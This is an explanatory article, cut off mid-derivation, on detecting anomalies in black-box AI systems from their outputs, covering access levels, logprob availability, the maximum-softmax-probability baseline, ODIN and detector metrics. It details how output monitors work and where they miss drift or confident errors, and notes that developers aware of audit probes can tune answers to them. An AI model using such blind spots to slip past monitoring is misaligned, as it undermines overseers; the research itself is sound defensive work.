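# Detecting anomalies in black-box AI systems from their outputs: confidence, derivatives and change over time

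## What can be learned from a system's outputs alone

Output-based anomaly detection means looking for problems in an AI system by studying its outputs. The observer sends inputs, or monitors other people's, and compares the outputs with those collected under normal conditions. This requires no access to the model's internals. A company that rents a language model over the internet usually has no other way to check it, and neither does a regulator who wants to know whether the public still gets the approved version of a product.

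Most of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. A language model repeatedly picks the next token, a word or piece of a word, until the text is complete. It is in effect a classifier that runs once per token, so some methods invented for images also work on text.

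### Levels of access

How much an observer can learn depends first on how much access the system's owner gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows three levels of access from software testing. With black-box access, an observer can send inputs of their own design and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some limited internal information, such as the probabilities from which the system samples its answer. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, its gradients and the freedom to train it further. Gradients are derivatives that measure how an output responds to small changes in the numbers used to compute it. For output monitoring, the important additions are the probabilities at the grey-box level and the weights and gradients at the white-box level.

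The terms for levels of access are not settled. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, define grey-box access as access to a deployment's records, such as logs, prompts and traces of tool use. By this definition, a firm that builds a product on someone else's model has grey-box access even if it never sees the model's probabilities. The two authors call the levels idealized postures because real investigators tend to have only parts of each. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access to log-probabilities as a separate level, and black-box access as the weakest form and the minimum an audit should have.

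Providers can also change which outputs they return, so a monitor that relies on token probabilities may stop working when a new model comes out. A log-probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a token. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced that Google's Gemini service would return logprobs and wrote that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". J_Kvt later reported, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that the feature worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but failed on the newer models. The reply was that 3.X models no longer return logprobs and that this was intended. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes an error message that includes the words "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Chauvin,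 Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, got logprobs from 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers.

### Four kinds of anomaly

The word "anomaly" is imprecise. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace it to a 1969 definition of anomalies as observations that "appear to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". They note that someone must still choose how to measure deviation and decide how much counts as marked. They also found that researchers use the four terms in the title interchangeably, though the problems differ in detail. Sorting anomalies by what has gone wrong is more useful to an outside observer, because the same odd-looking output can have several different causes.

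The input may be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. For example, a classifier trained on ten kinds of object may receive a photograph of something else. An ordinary classifier has no option to reject the input, so it returns one of its ten labels, all of which are wrong.

A model can also give a wrong answer to an ordinary input. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a network that mislabelled 4.81% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. All of those images came from the same distribution as the training data, so a perfect OOD detector would have flagged none of the mistakes. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution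 Examples in Neural Networks*, treated detecting wrong answers and detecting OOD inputs as separate problems. Predicting which answers are wrong, whatever distribution the inputs come from, is called misclassification detection.

The mix of inputs can change even when no single input is unusual. For example, a hospital's model may begin to receive more elderly patients, all similar to patients in its training data. Such a shift may or may not make the model's answers worse, so an observer who detects it still does not know whether they have. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a method that aims to raise an alarm only when a shift worsens the model's performance.

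Finally, the model or the product around it may change while the inputs stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues list possible changes including further training, quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save money), and a move to different processors. The system's behavior can also change without any change to the weights. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before each conversation. Grok's developer, xAI, and its staff attributed two of these incidents to rogue employees and one to a bad update. From outside, a new prompt or output filter can look just like a new model. Casper and colleagues note that an observer with black-box access cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system.

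### Level, derivative and change

One of the three things we can measure in a system's outputs is the level, which is the value of an output at one moment. In practice, the level is usually confidence, the probability that the system gives to its top answer.

The derivative is how much an output changes per small change in another variable, which always has to be named. If S is the output score, x the input, θ the model's parameters (its weights) and t time, the candidates are ∂S/∂x, ∂S/∂θ and ΔS/Δt, which measure quite different things.

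"Output derivative" does not appear to name any single established method, and researchers instead write about gradients, Jacobians or plain differences. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) uses the input-output Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value, and reports that it varies drastically with how close an input lies to the training data. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) uses gradients to estimate which features a network lacks for representing an unfamiliar input, on the grounds that networks are too often overconfident about the features they have. Liu's *Gradient-Based Monitoring of Learning Machines* uses derivatives in a statistical test for whether some component of a learning system has changed over time.

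Exact gradients need white-box access, but an observer who sees probabilities can approximate the derivative with respect to one number in the input by adding a small amount h to it and computing (S(x + h) − S(x))/h. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, so approximating the full gradient for one image takes 3,073 queries. An observer who sees only labels learns little this way, because a small change to the input usually doesn't change the label. Text has no small steps between one word and the next, so the observer must also judge what counts as a small change. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, describes a cruder sign that a black-box observer can still check for: if the input hardly changes but the output changes drastically, something may have misled the network.

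Output change is the difference between outputs, or between their distributions, at two times. Dividing it by the elapsed time gives a derivative in time. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, show how level, change and derivative can be used together on one stream of readings. Their design checks whether an output is outside its permitted band now, whether it has recently begun to oscillate, and whether its trend will take it outside the band within the next few readings. They had results only for checks on the present moment, so only the design itself supported the other two kinds of check.

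### Logits, softmax and thresholds

Confidence comes out of a short calculation. A classifier first computes a raw score for each possible answer, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, is a number, normally 1, that divides the logits before they are converted to probabilities. For three answers with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising T to 10 flattens them to 37%, 33% and 30%, while lowering it to 0.5 raises the top answer's probability to 87%.

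Because the exponential in the formula grows so fast, a modest increase in one logit has a large effect on the probabilities. Raising the 2 to a 4, for example, increases the top probability from 67% to 94%. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same 67%, 24% and 9% as logits of 2, 1 and 0. An observer who sees only the probabilities therefore can't tell whether all the logits are low, which could be a hint that none of the answers fits.

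Logprobs carry the same information in another form. In one of Dong's examples, a model labels the tone of a sentence "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214, which is a probability of exp(−0.0214), or about 97.9%.

A score becomes a detector when someone sets a threshold, such as raising an alarm whenever the top probability falls below 80%. Hendrycks and Gimpel used this top probability, called the maximum softmax probability, as their baseline score. Liang and colleagues refined it into ODIN, which also uses temperature scaling and the score's derivative with respect to the input.

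### Scoring a detector

A more sensitive alarm threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more normal inputs. Researchers therefore use several summary measures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

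FPR at 95% TPR is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. Lower is better. A detector can score well on AUROC and poorly on this measure. For the softmax baseline on one pair of image collections, Liang and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.3% but an FPR at 95% TPR of 34.7%, which means that the detector accepted about a third of the OOD images as normal.

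AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of cases marked positive that are positive, and recall is the share of all positive cases that the detector finds. AUPR depends on how common the positive class is. If 5% of cases are positive, random guessing gives an AUPR of about 5%, so a score of 40% is much better than guessing.

Authors disagree about which class to call positive. Liang and colleagues call normal images positive, so their false positives are missed anomalies. Kaakai and Raffi call degraded images positive, so their false positives are false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel report AUPR with each class as positive in turn. Swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged, but it can change AUPR a great deal and it changes what the false positive rate measures. False positive rates from two papers are therefore directly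 comparable only if both papers call the same class positive.

### Rare anomalies and false alarms

The person answering the alarms cares how many of them are real, which can't be worked out from any of these measures alone because it also depends on how rare anomalies are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are anomalous, and a detector accepts 95% of normal inputs and 4.3% of anomalous ones. These rates are ODIN's best-known result, for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with crops from another image collection, TinyImageNet.

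| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous inputs | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Normal inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All inputs | 591 | 9,409 | 10,000 |

The detector misses only four anomalies, but just 96 of its 591 alarms, about one in six, are real. If anomalies made up one input in a thousand, about one in fifty of the same detector's alarms would be real. Liang and colleagues tested with strange and ordinary images in about equal numbers, and in such a mixture 95% of this detector's alarms would be real.

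A detector with a lower FPR at 95% TPR would barely help. Even one that accepted no anomalies at this threshold would raise 100 true alarms and the same 495 false ones, because the threshold rejects 5% of normal inputs by definition. The remedy is a threshold that accepts more of the normal inputs. Accepting 99.9% of them would reduce the false alarms to about ten, but a figure measured at 95% doesn't show how many anomalies would still trigger an alarm.

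Kaakai and Raffi's monitor checked the images fed to a Renault model that inspects welds in a car factory, and treated the model as a black box. LNE, a French testing laboratory, tried the monitor on 11,000 images. Recall was between 0.90 and 1.0, depending on the type of blur or bad lighting. Precision was between 0.68 and 0.79, so between a fifth and a third of the alarms were false. The share of false alarms will be higher on the production line if spoiled images are rarer there than in the test.

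### Live traffic and fixed probes

An observer can collect outputs from whatever users happen to send, or send inputs of the observer's own choosing. Live traffic has the advantage of being the thing that matters, but it mixes two sources of change. The frequency of an output y at time t is

Pₜ(y) = Σₓ Pₜ(x) · Mₜ(y | x)

where Pₜ(x) is how often input x arrives and Mₜ(y | x) is how often the system answers it with y. Either factor can move. The Alan Turing Institute, in its description of anomaly detection, gives the example of a moderation system that starts flagging many more posts than usual, which could mean that the model has drifted, that someone is attacking it, or that users are behaving differently.

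The share of posts a system flags can rise because more posts are abusive or because the model has got worse, and the total alone doesn't show which. In a hypothetical example, 1% of posts are abusive, and the system flags 90% of abusive posts and 1% of harmless ones, which comes to 1.89% of all posts. If abuse doubles to 2% of posts, the rate rises to 2.78%. The rate also rises to 2.78% if abuse stays at 1% but an update makes the system flag 1.9% of harmless posts.

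A fixed probe is an input that the observer sends repeatedly and unchanged, so a systematic change in the answers has to come from the system. Probes may be the only tool available to an outside regulator, who has no user traffic to watch. But they reveal nothing about unusual inputs or changes in who uses the system, and they test only the behaviour that somebody thought to probe. Casper and colleagues warn that the choice of queries biases the results, and that developers who know the test cases can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Chauvin and colleagues add that some providers may serve different variants of a model depending on the query, so a probe might not reach the same variant as a customer.

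Detecting change with probes also requires earlier outputs for comparison. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that silent updates by the provider break reproducibility, since an investigator may be unable to query the version that was running when an incident happened. They recommend keeping transcripts with timestamps and version numbers. For change detection, this means recording a baseline before anyone suspects a problem.

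### Two-sample tests

The same probe can return different answers even when the system has not changed. Language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the probabilities themselves vary between requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and saw the logprobs fluctuate around their averages. Successive requests may run on different processors, and other customers' requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the system has changed, and the observer has to compare collections of answers.

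A two-sample test assesses whether two sets of outputs come from different distributions. Suppose an observer sends a probe ten times on Monday and ten times on Friday and finds that the average logprob of the top token has dropped. The null hypothesis is that both sets of ten values come from the same distribution. A permutation test pools the twenty values, splits them at random into two groups of ten, records the difference between the group averages, and repeats this many times. If 12 of 1,000 random splits give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 0.012. When the p-value falls below a significance level chosen in advance, often 0.05, the observer rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the distributions differ.

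The differences a test can find depend on what it compares. Comparing averages misses a change that widens the spread without changing the average. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Liang and colleagues used to measure how far apart two sets of images were, can detect more kinds of difference. It uses a function that scores the similarity of any two items. The average similarity within one set is added to the average similarity within the other, and twice the average similarity between the sets is subtracted. The result is close to zero when the sets are alike.

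Rejecting the null hypothesis establishes a difference, but doesn't show what caused it or whether the system got better or worse. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to distinguish between sources of change, since any of them could disrupt an application. Failing to reject the null hypothesis is even weaker evidence, because ten answers may be too few to reveal a small change.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. An observer who runs a test at the 0.05 level every hour runs 8,760 tests a year, and should expect up to about 438 false alarms if the system never changes. A level of 0.0001 would reduce that to about one a year, but the tests would then miss smaller changes or need more samples to find them.

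## Maximum softmax probability: the 2016 baseline

A classifier can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, leaving the user with no warning of the error. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether the probabilities could still help detect misclassified examples and OOD inputs.

For both tasks they used the same score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

MSP(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

A low MSP counts as suspicious. For example, an input with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has an MSP of 0.94, and an input with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has an MSP of 0.67. The classifier gives both the same label, but a detector with a threshold of 0.8 accepts the first and flags the second.

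A plausible reason why OOD inputs score lower is that they tend to produce smaller activations, the numbers computed inside the network. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), a study of software that picks medical terms out of text, points out that this is because such inputs are unlikely to contain the features that the network learned to tell classes apart by. But an ordinary input that is ambiguous also gets a low score, and should. An MSP of 0.67 could come from a blurred photograph of a cat that might be a dog or from a photograph of a teapot, and the score alone can't distinguish the two.

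### Results on images

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier in the usual way, split its test examples into those it classified correctly and those it got wrong, and measured how well the MSP separated the two groups. For OOD detection, they replaced the misclassified examples with inputs from other sources. The detector needs no training of its own and no examples of anomalies.

The experiments used three image collections: MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits; CIFAR-10; and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and is much harder to classify. The digit classifier was a small three-layer network, and the other two were deeper networks of a kind common at the time.

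| | Test error | AUROC for errors | AUPR for errors (guessing) | Mean MSP of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 97% | 48% (1.7%) | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 93% | 43% (5%) | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 62% (21%) | 66% |

The AUROC falls as the classifier gets worse, so detection is worse when there are more errors to catch. However, three datasets are not much evidence for a general rule.

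In the OOD tests, the CIFAR-10 network's MSP separated CIFAR-10 test images from pictures in SUN, a collection of 397 kinds of scene, with an AUROC of 95%. For the CIFAR-100 network, the AUROC against the same scenes was 91%. For the digit classifier, it was 96% against handwritten characters from another collection but only 85% against printed letters.

Anyone reproducing these numbers will find the definition of "normal" ambiguous. In the general description of the method, only correctly classified test images count as normal, but in the description of the image experiments, the whole test set does. Leaving out the misclassified images should make the separation look slightly better, because they tend to have low scores.

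### Ranking and calibration

The digit classifier gave images of pure Gaussian noise a mean MSP of 91%. MSP still distinguished this noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most real digits scored even higher. That AUROC means a randomly chosen digit had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen noise image about nine times in ten.

The paper's central point is that the probability misleads as a statement of confidence but still puts inputs in a useful order, so nobody should choose a threshold by what the number seems to mean. The noise images had a mean score of 91%, and no score can exceed 100%, so fewer than half of them can have scored below 80%. A threshold of 80% would therefore have let most of the noise through. A threshold for this network has to come from the scores of real digits and would probably lie well above 90%.

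The CIFAR-100 network gave Gaussian noise a mean MSP of 77%, although a network with no basis for choosing among the hundred classes should give each about 1%. Hendrycks and Gimpel write that the mean for OOD images is above 75%, but their table includes lower values, such as 56% for SUN scenes on the same network, which is still far above 1%.

They also cite the high MSP of wrong answers, in the last column of the table above, as a sign that the probabilities mislead. This is weaker evidence, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have a high MSP when it is wrong. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. If a classifier was right on 95% of images and gave every answer a probability of 95%, it would be perfectly calibrated, and its wrong answers would have a mean MSP of 95%. A high MSP on noise is stronger evidence,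 because no digit label for noise can be right.

The same imaginary classifier gives every image the same score, so its AUROC is 50% and it is useless for detecting errors. Conversely, halving all the scores of a good detector ruins its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) treats ranking and calibration as independent requirements, and argues that anyone who only wants to separate high scores from low ones needs just the ranking. They can set the cut-off on a validation set, which is a set of examples held out for such purposes. Those examples need labels if the rule is "let through at most 5% errors", because someone has to count the errors, but not if it is "send the lowest 20% to a human".

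Improving calibration does little for detection, though it still matters when a person reads the confidence score or when a decision weighs it against the consequences of a mistake. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. If recalibration preserves the order of the scores, a classifier that answers a given share of inputs will still answer exactly the same ones. In their tests on CIFAR-100 with three networks, adjusting the temperature improved calibration but left the distance from a perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced that distance most, because averaging changes the order of the inputs.

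Temperature can slightly change how inputs rank by MSP, because it scales all the logits, not just the top probability. At T = 1, logits of 2, 0 and 0 give an MSP of 79%, and logits of 1, 0 and −9 give 73%. At T = 5, the first falls to 43% and the second to 51%, so the second now ranks higher. Liang and colleagues built ODIN partly on this effect.

The ranking usually holds in practice, but it can fail. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (2021) reports tests on tabular data about wines and census respondents in which the confidence of a neural network and of a simpler statistical model had an AUROC below 50% for OOD inputs. These models tended to be more confident about OOD inputs than about normal ones, so a detector that flagged low confidence would have done worse than chance. An observer could not have discovered this from the outputs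 alone and would have needed some inputs already known to be OOD.

### What the AUPR adds

On CIFAR-10, maximum softmax probability detects classification errors with an AUROC of 93% and, with errors as the positive class, an AUPR of 43%. That AUPR is far better than guessing, but the AUROC alone would make the problem look nearly solved.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give a pair of formulas that show where the difference comes from:

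AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPR = 1 − P(negative) · E[FPR(t) / P(flagged at t)]

Here t is the threshold at which the detector only just flags a given positive case. FPR(t) is the share of negative cases it also flags at that threshold, and E is the average over all positive cases.

The network misclassified 496 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set and got the other 9,504 right. An AUROC of 93% means that, averaged over the 496 errors, the threshold needed to catch an error also flags 7% of the correctly classified images. That is about 665 images, more than the total number of errors. The AUPR reflects these false alarms because it is based on the share of flagged images that are errors. Averaged over the same thresholds, 43% of the flagged images are errors and the rest are false alarms.

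The AUPR can also mislead, because it tends to rise with the classifier's error rate. It is higher on CIFAR-100 (62%) than on CIFAR-10 (43%), although the detector separates correct from incorrect predictions less well on CIFAR-100, as measured by AUROC. The CIFAR-100 network makes four times as many errors, so a flagged image is more likely to be one. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect AUPR for error detection, so they ask researchers to report the classifier's accuracy as well.

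They included the AUPR because AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, likewise warned that the curves behind AUROC can mislead readers about reliability when the classes are very unequal in size. McDermott and colleagues dispute that rarity by itself makes the AUPR the better measure. AUROC improves equally whichever ranking mistake is corrected, while AUPR improves more when the mistake is among the most suspicious cases. Which is preferable depends on how people will use the detector. The AUPR seems better suited to someone who can check only the few most suspicious answers, but they would have to recompute it for the error rate they actually face, since the published 43% holds only where about one answer in twenty is wrong.

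### Text and speech

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether the score worked outside images, and most of their experiments use text. The first used a classifier that sorts film reviews from the website IMDB into positive and negative. Its MSP detected errors with an AUROC of 82%. It was better at detecting text from other sources, with an AUROC of 95% for reviews of other products and 94% for snippets by professional film critics.

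To get OOD examples that resemble the training data, they trained topic classifiers on some of the topics in a collection and held out the rest. The AUROC for detecting the held-out topics was 95% with 12 of 52 news subjects held out, 92% with two of eight, and only 75% with five of 20 internet newsgroups. The newsgroup classifier's AUROC for detecting its own errors was 89%, so its probabilities were much less informative about unfamiliar topics than about ordinary mistakes.

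The weakest result came from a program trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles to label each word with its part of speech. MSP separated words in tweets from words in the newspaper moderately well, with an AUROC of 80%, but barely separated words in weblogs, with 61%. The program gave the weblog words a mean MSP of 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblog examples are unusually close to the training data. The failure may be harmless if the program labels weblogs nearly as well as newspapers, but they do not report whether it does. Still, a deployed system's inputs are likely to drift gradually into slightly different material, and MSP gives little warning of such drift.

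The MSP had to be modified for the speech experiment, which used a network that turns recordings into a sequence of phones, the basic sounds of a language. At most moments the network predicts a "blank", meaning no new sound. It does so with high confidence whatever the recording, so the plain MSP would mostly measure confidence in blanks. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore removed the blank's logit before applying the softmax, which is equivalent to dividing the other probabilities by one minus the blank's. An observer can do this with the full set of probabilities, but not with the top one alone.

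With that change, the score separated clean recordings from ones with added background noise, such as a train or a restaurant, with AUROCs of 98% to 100%, and from Chinese speech with an AUROC of 85%. They did not test error detection here, because transcripts can be partly wrong, with no natural line between right and wrong.

The detector achieved these near-perfect figures by picking out recordings on which the system was already failing badly. The noise more than doubled the number of corrections that the system's transcripts needed, although a listener could still hear the speakers clearly.

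### A second detector that reconstructs the input

Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a detector that uses more than the classifier's confidence. They attached a decoder to the network, which tries to rebuild the input from the network's internal representation, and trained the classifier and decoder together on normal data. They then froze both and trained what they call an abnormality module to tell clean inputs from artificially corrupted ones, using how well the decoder reconstructed them. The module outputs a score for how normal the input looks.

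They tried it on a different speech network, which identifies the phone (speech sound) in the middle of a short stretch of audio. Background noise barely affected this network's accuracy. Its error rate was 29.69% on the normal test set and averaged 30.43% on the distorted recordings, so the softmax score carried little information about whether a recording was distorted.

| AUROC | Softmax score | Abnormality module |
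|---|---|---|
| Speech with restaurant noise | 68% | 95% |
| Speech with car noise | 70% | 98% |
| Speech with airport noise | 75% | 100% |
| Chinese speech | 79% | 90% |
| Average of nine speech tests | 80% | 97% |
| Average of five digit tests | 93% | 100% |

The module did better in all 14 of these comparisons, although according to the paper's introduction it doesn't beat the baseline on every task. It had some advantage because it was trained on corrupted examples, while the softmax baseline used none. In the speech tests, the module was trained on synthetic noise and tested on realistic noise, so some of what it learned carried over to new kinds of noise.

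The comparison between the two speech networks suggests that the MSP drops when the classifier is uncertain, not whenever the input is unusual. An unusual input gets a normal score if the classifier confidently assigns it to a class, whether or not that class is correct.

An outside observer cannot use the abnormality module, because it requires access to the network's internal layers and training data, and the ability to train new parts. An outsider with enough normal inputs could train a separate model to reconstruct them, but this would test only the inputs, not how the monitored system responds to them.

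### What an outside observer needs

Computing the MSP takes one query and one number from the response, whereas approximating the gradient for an image takes thousands of queries. If the service returns the probability of its answer, the observer can score live traffic without sending extra queries.

Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024), in *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*, measured how much each additional piece of a model's output helps detect anomalies. They used CLIP, a model that sorts images into classes described in words, and averaged the results of five tests with images from classes not on its list.

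| What the service returns | Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Change of label when the image is blended with others | 63.2% |
| Top probability | MSP | 87.5% |
| All probabilities | Entropy, a measure of how spread out they are | 89.1% |
| Logits | Highest logit | 88.8% |

Adding the top probability to a bare label brings by far the largest improvement. With only a label, there is no score to start from, and Lee and colleagues had to query the model repeatedly with blended images to do somewhat better than guessing. Everything beyond the top probability added less than two percentage points. An outsider who can ask a provider for one extra thing should probably ask for the top probability. This is more complicated for language models because they produce a probability for every token, and an answer may contain hundreds of tokens.

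The observer also needs a record of scores for normal inputs to set the threshold, and this record can go out of date. Suppose the provider recalibrates its model by raising the temperature from 1 to 2. Every label stays the same, but the MSP for logits of 4, 1 and 0 falls from 94% to 74%, so a detector with a threshold of 80% begins to flag an input that it used to accept. The observer sees a burst of alarms even though the inputs have not changed.

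Limited numerical precision can also make it impossible to rank inputs by their scores. The clinical study mentioned above describes cases in which the top probability is exactly 1.0 for many inputs, both normal and OOD. A service that rounds probabilities to two decimals would cause a similar problem for a model like the digit classifier if most of its scores are close to 100%.

### The baseline's role today

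Hendrycks and Gimpel did not expect their figures to last. They wrote that later researchers should compare any new detector with the MSP of whatever classifier they are using, and need not use the same networks or datasets. Researchers still use this procedure, although the networks of 2016 are now obsolete.

The score is still competitive for error detection. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, call it the canonical baseline for failure prediction, which *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) treats as another name for misclassification detection. They compared it with 19 other methods on corrupted and otherwise unusual versions of images from ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes. In their detailed results for three networks, its average AUROC was between 83% and 85%. It beat every other method that uses only the logits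 and every method that uses only the network's internal features. Many of the feature-based methods were designed for OOD detection, which Shin and Kim argue is a different task from finding confident mistakes on familiar classes.

Their own detector, CANARY, combines the MSP with a measure of how typical the internal features are for the predicted class. On the same three networks, it improved the average AUROC by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. It addresses what they regard as a weakness of the baseline, which is that the MSP reduces all the internal features to a single value. One of their networks describes each image with 768 numbers before choosing a label. Near any given image, the MSP changes appreciably only when those numbers change in one particular direction, so an image can be odd in many other ways and still score high. CANARY can detect some of these oddities, but it needs the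 internal features and the training images, which an outside observer doesn't have.

In OOD detection, the MSP serves mainly as a baseline for other methods to beat. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares other detectors against it on photographs of plant diseases. The first alternative it tests replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. With a softmax, an image that fits no class well can still get a high probability for the class that fits it best. Because of such cases, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls the score "a useful baseline rather than a sufficient safety mechanism".

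## ODIN: temperature and the derivative with respect to the input

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranks inputs usefully, but many OOD images still score as high as normal ones. Liang and colleagues designed ODIN ("out-of-distribution detector for neural networks") to reduce this overlap without retraining the classifier. ODIN also uses the top softmax probability as its score, but it first alters the image slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident, then computes the probability at a very high temperature. These changes help only if they shift the scores of normal and OOD images by different amounts.

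### The algorithm

For an image x, ODIN works as follows.

1. Feed x to the classifier, divide the logits by T (usually 1,000) and apply the softmax. The highest probability is the score S(x; T).
2. Compute the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to the input. It contains one derivative for each number in the image.
3. Add ε to every number whose derivative is positive, and subtract ε from every number whose derivative is negative. This gives a new image x̃.
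4. Feed x̃ to the classifier and compute S(x̃; T) at the same temperature.
5. Accept the image as normal if this second score is above a threshold, and flag it otherwise.

The third step in symbols is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

ODIN uses the altered image only for detection. If the detector accepts the image, the user gets the classifier's label for the original, so ODIN doesn't affect accuracy.

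The alteration is far too small to see. The largest ε that Liang and colleagues tried was 0.004, and for one network they most often chose 0.0014. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0014 is about a third of the gap between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. An attacker uses the same kind of step to lower the score of the correct label. ODIN instead raises the score of the label the network has already picked, so it doesn't need to know the correct one.

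### Why a high temperature changes the order

A four-class classifier might give one image logits of 10, 9, 0 and 0 and another logits of 5, 0, 0 and 0.

| Logits | Mean gap to the top logit | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 10 | Score at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0, 0 | 7 | 73% | 37.9% | 25.13% |
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 98% | 35.5% | 25.09% |

At T = 1 the second image looks far more normal. The order reverses at a temperature just under 5, and at T = 1,000 the first image scores higher by only 0.04 percentage points.

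The reason is easier to see after dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the top answer's exponential:

S = 1 / Σᵢ exp(−gapᵢ / T)

Here gapᵢ is the top logit minus the logit of class i. At T = 1, a class with a gap of 1 adds 0.37 to the sum, and a class with a gap of 10 adds only 0.00005. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the gap to the second-highest logit, and that gap is very small for the first image.

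At a high temperature every gap/T is small, so exp(−gap/T) is approximately 1 − gap/T + gap²/2T². With N classes, this gives

S ≈ 1 / (N − (N−1)·U₁/T + (N−1)·U₂/2T²)

where U₁ is the average gap between the top logit and the others, and U₂ is the average squared gap. At T = 1,000 the first image's denominator is about 4 − 3·7/1,000 = 3.979, and the second's is about 4 − 3·5/1,000 = 3.985. The U₂ term is negligible, so the image with the larger average gap gets the higher score.

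This helps because of two patterns in the logits of real images. Liang and colleagues found that U₁ tends to be larger for normal images, which raises their scores. But U₂ also tends to be larger for normal images than for OOD images with the same U₁, and a larger U₂ lowers the score. They suggest this is because some classes resemble each other and others don't. On a crop from TinyImageNet, their network gave one class a high logit and the others similar, lower ones. On a photograph of a dog, it gave the vehicle classes much lower logits than "dog" but gave "cat" a close one, which lowers the score under an ordinary softmax.

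Raising the temperature removes most of that penalty. In the first example, the U₂ term is about half the size of the U₁ term at T = 10 and about 0.5% of its size at T = 1,000. Liang and colleagues saw little further improvement above T = 100 and proved that, as T increases, the detection error converges to a constant that depends on U₁, which does not vary with temperature. The exact value of T therefore matters little once it is high.

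The scores can no longer be read as confidence. With ten classes and T = 1,000, they all lie just above 10%, so a threshold needs several decimal places.

### Why the step in the input helps

The derivative half of ODIN rests on a first-order expansion, which approximates a small change in the score from its derivatives. Step 3 changes each number in the image by +ε or −ε, with the sign chosen to match the derivative. Each number therefore raises the log-score by about ε times the absolute value of its derivative. Added up over the image, this gives

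log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

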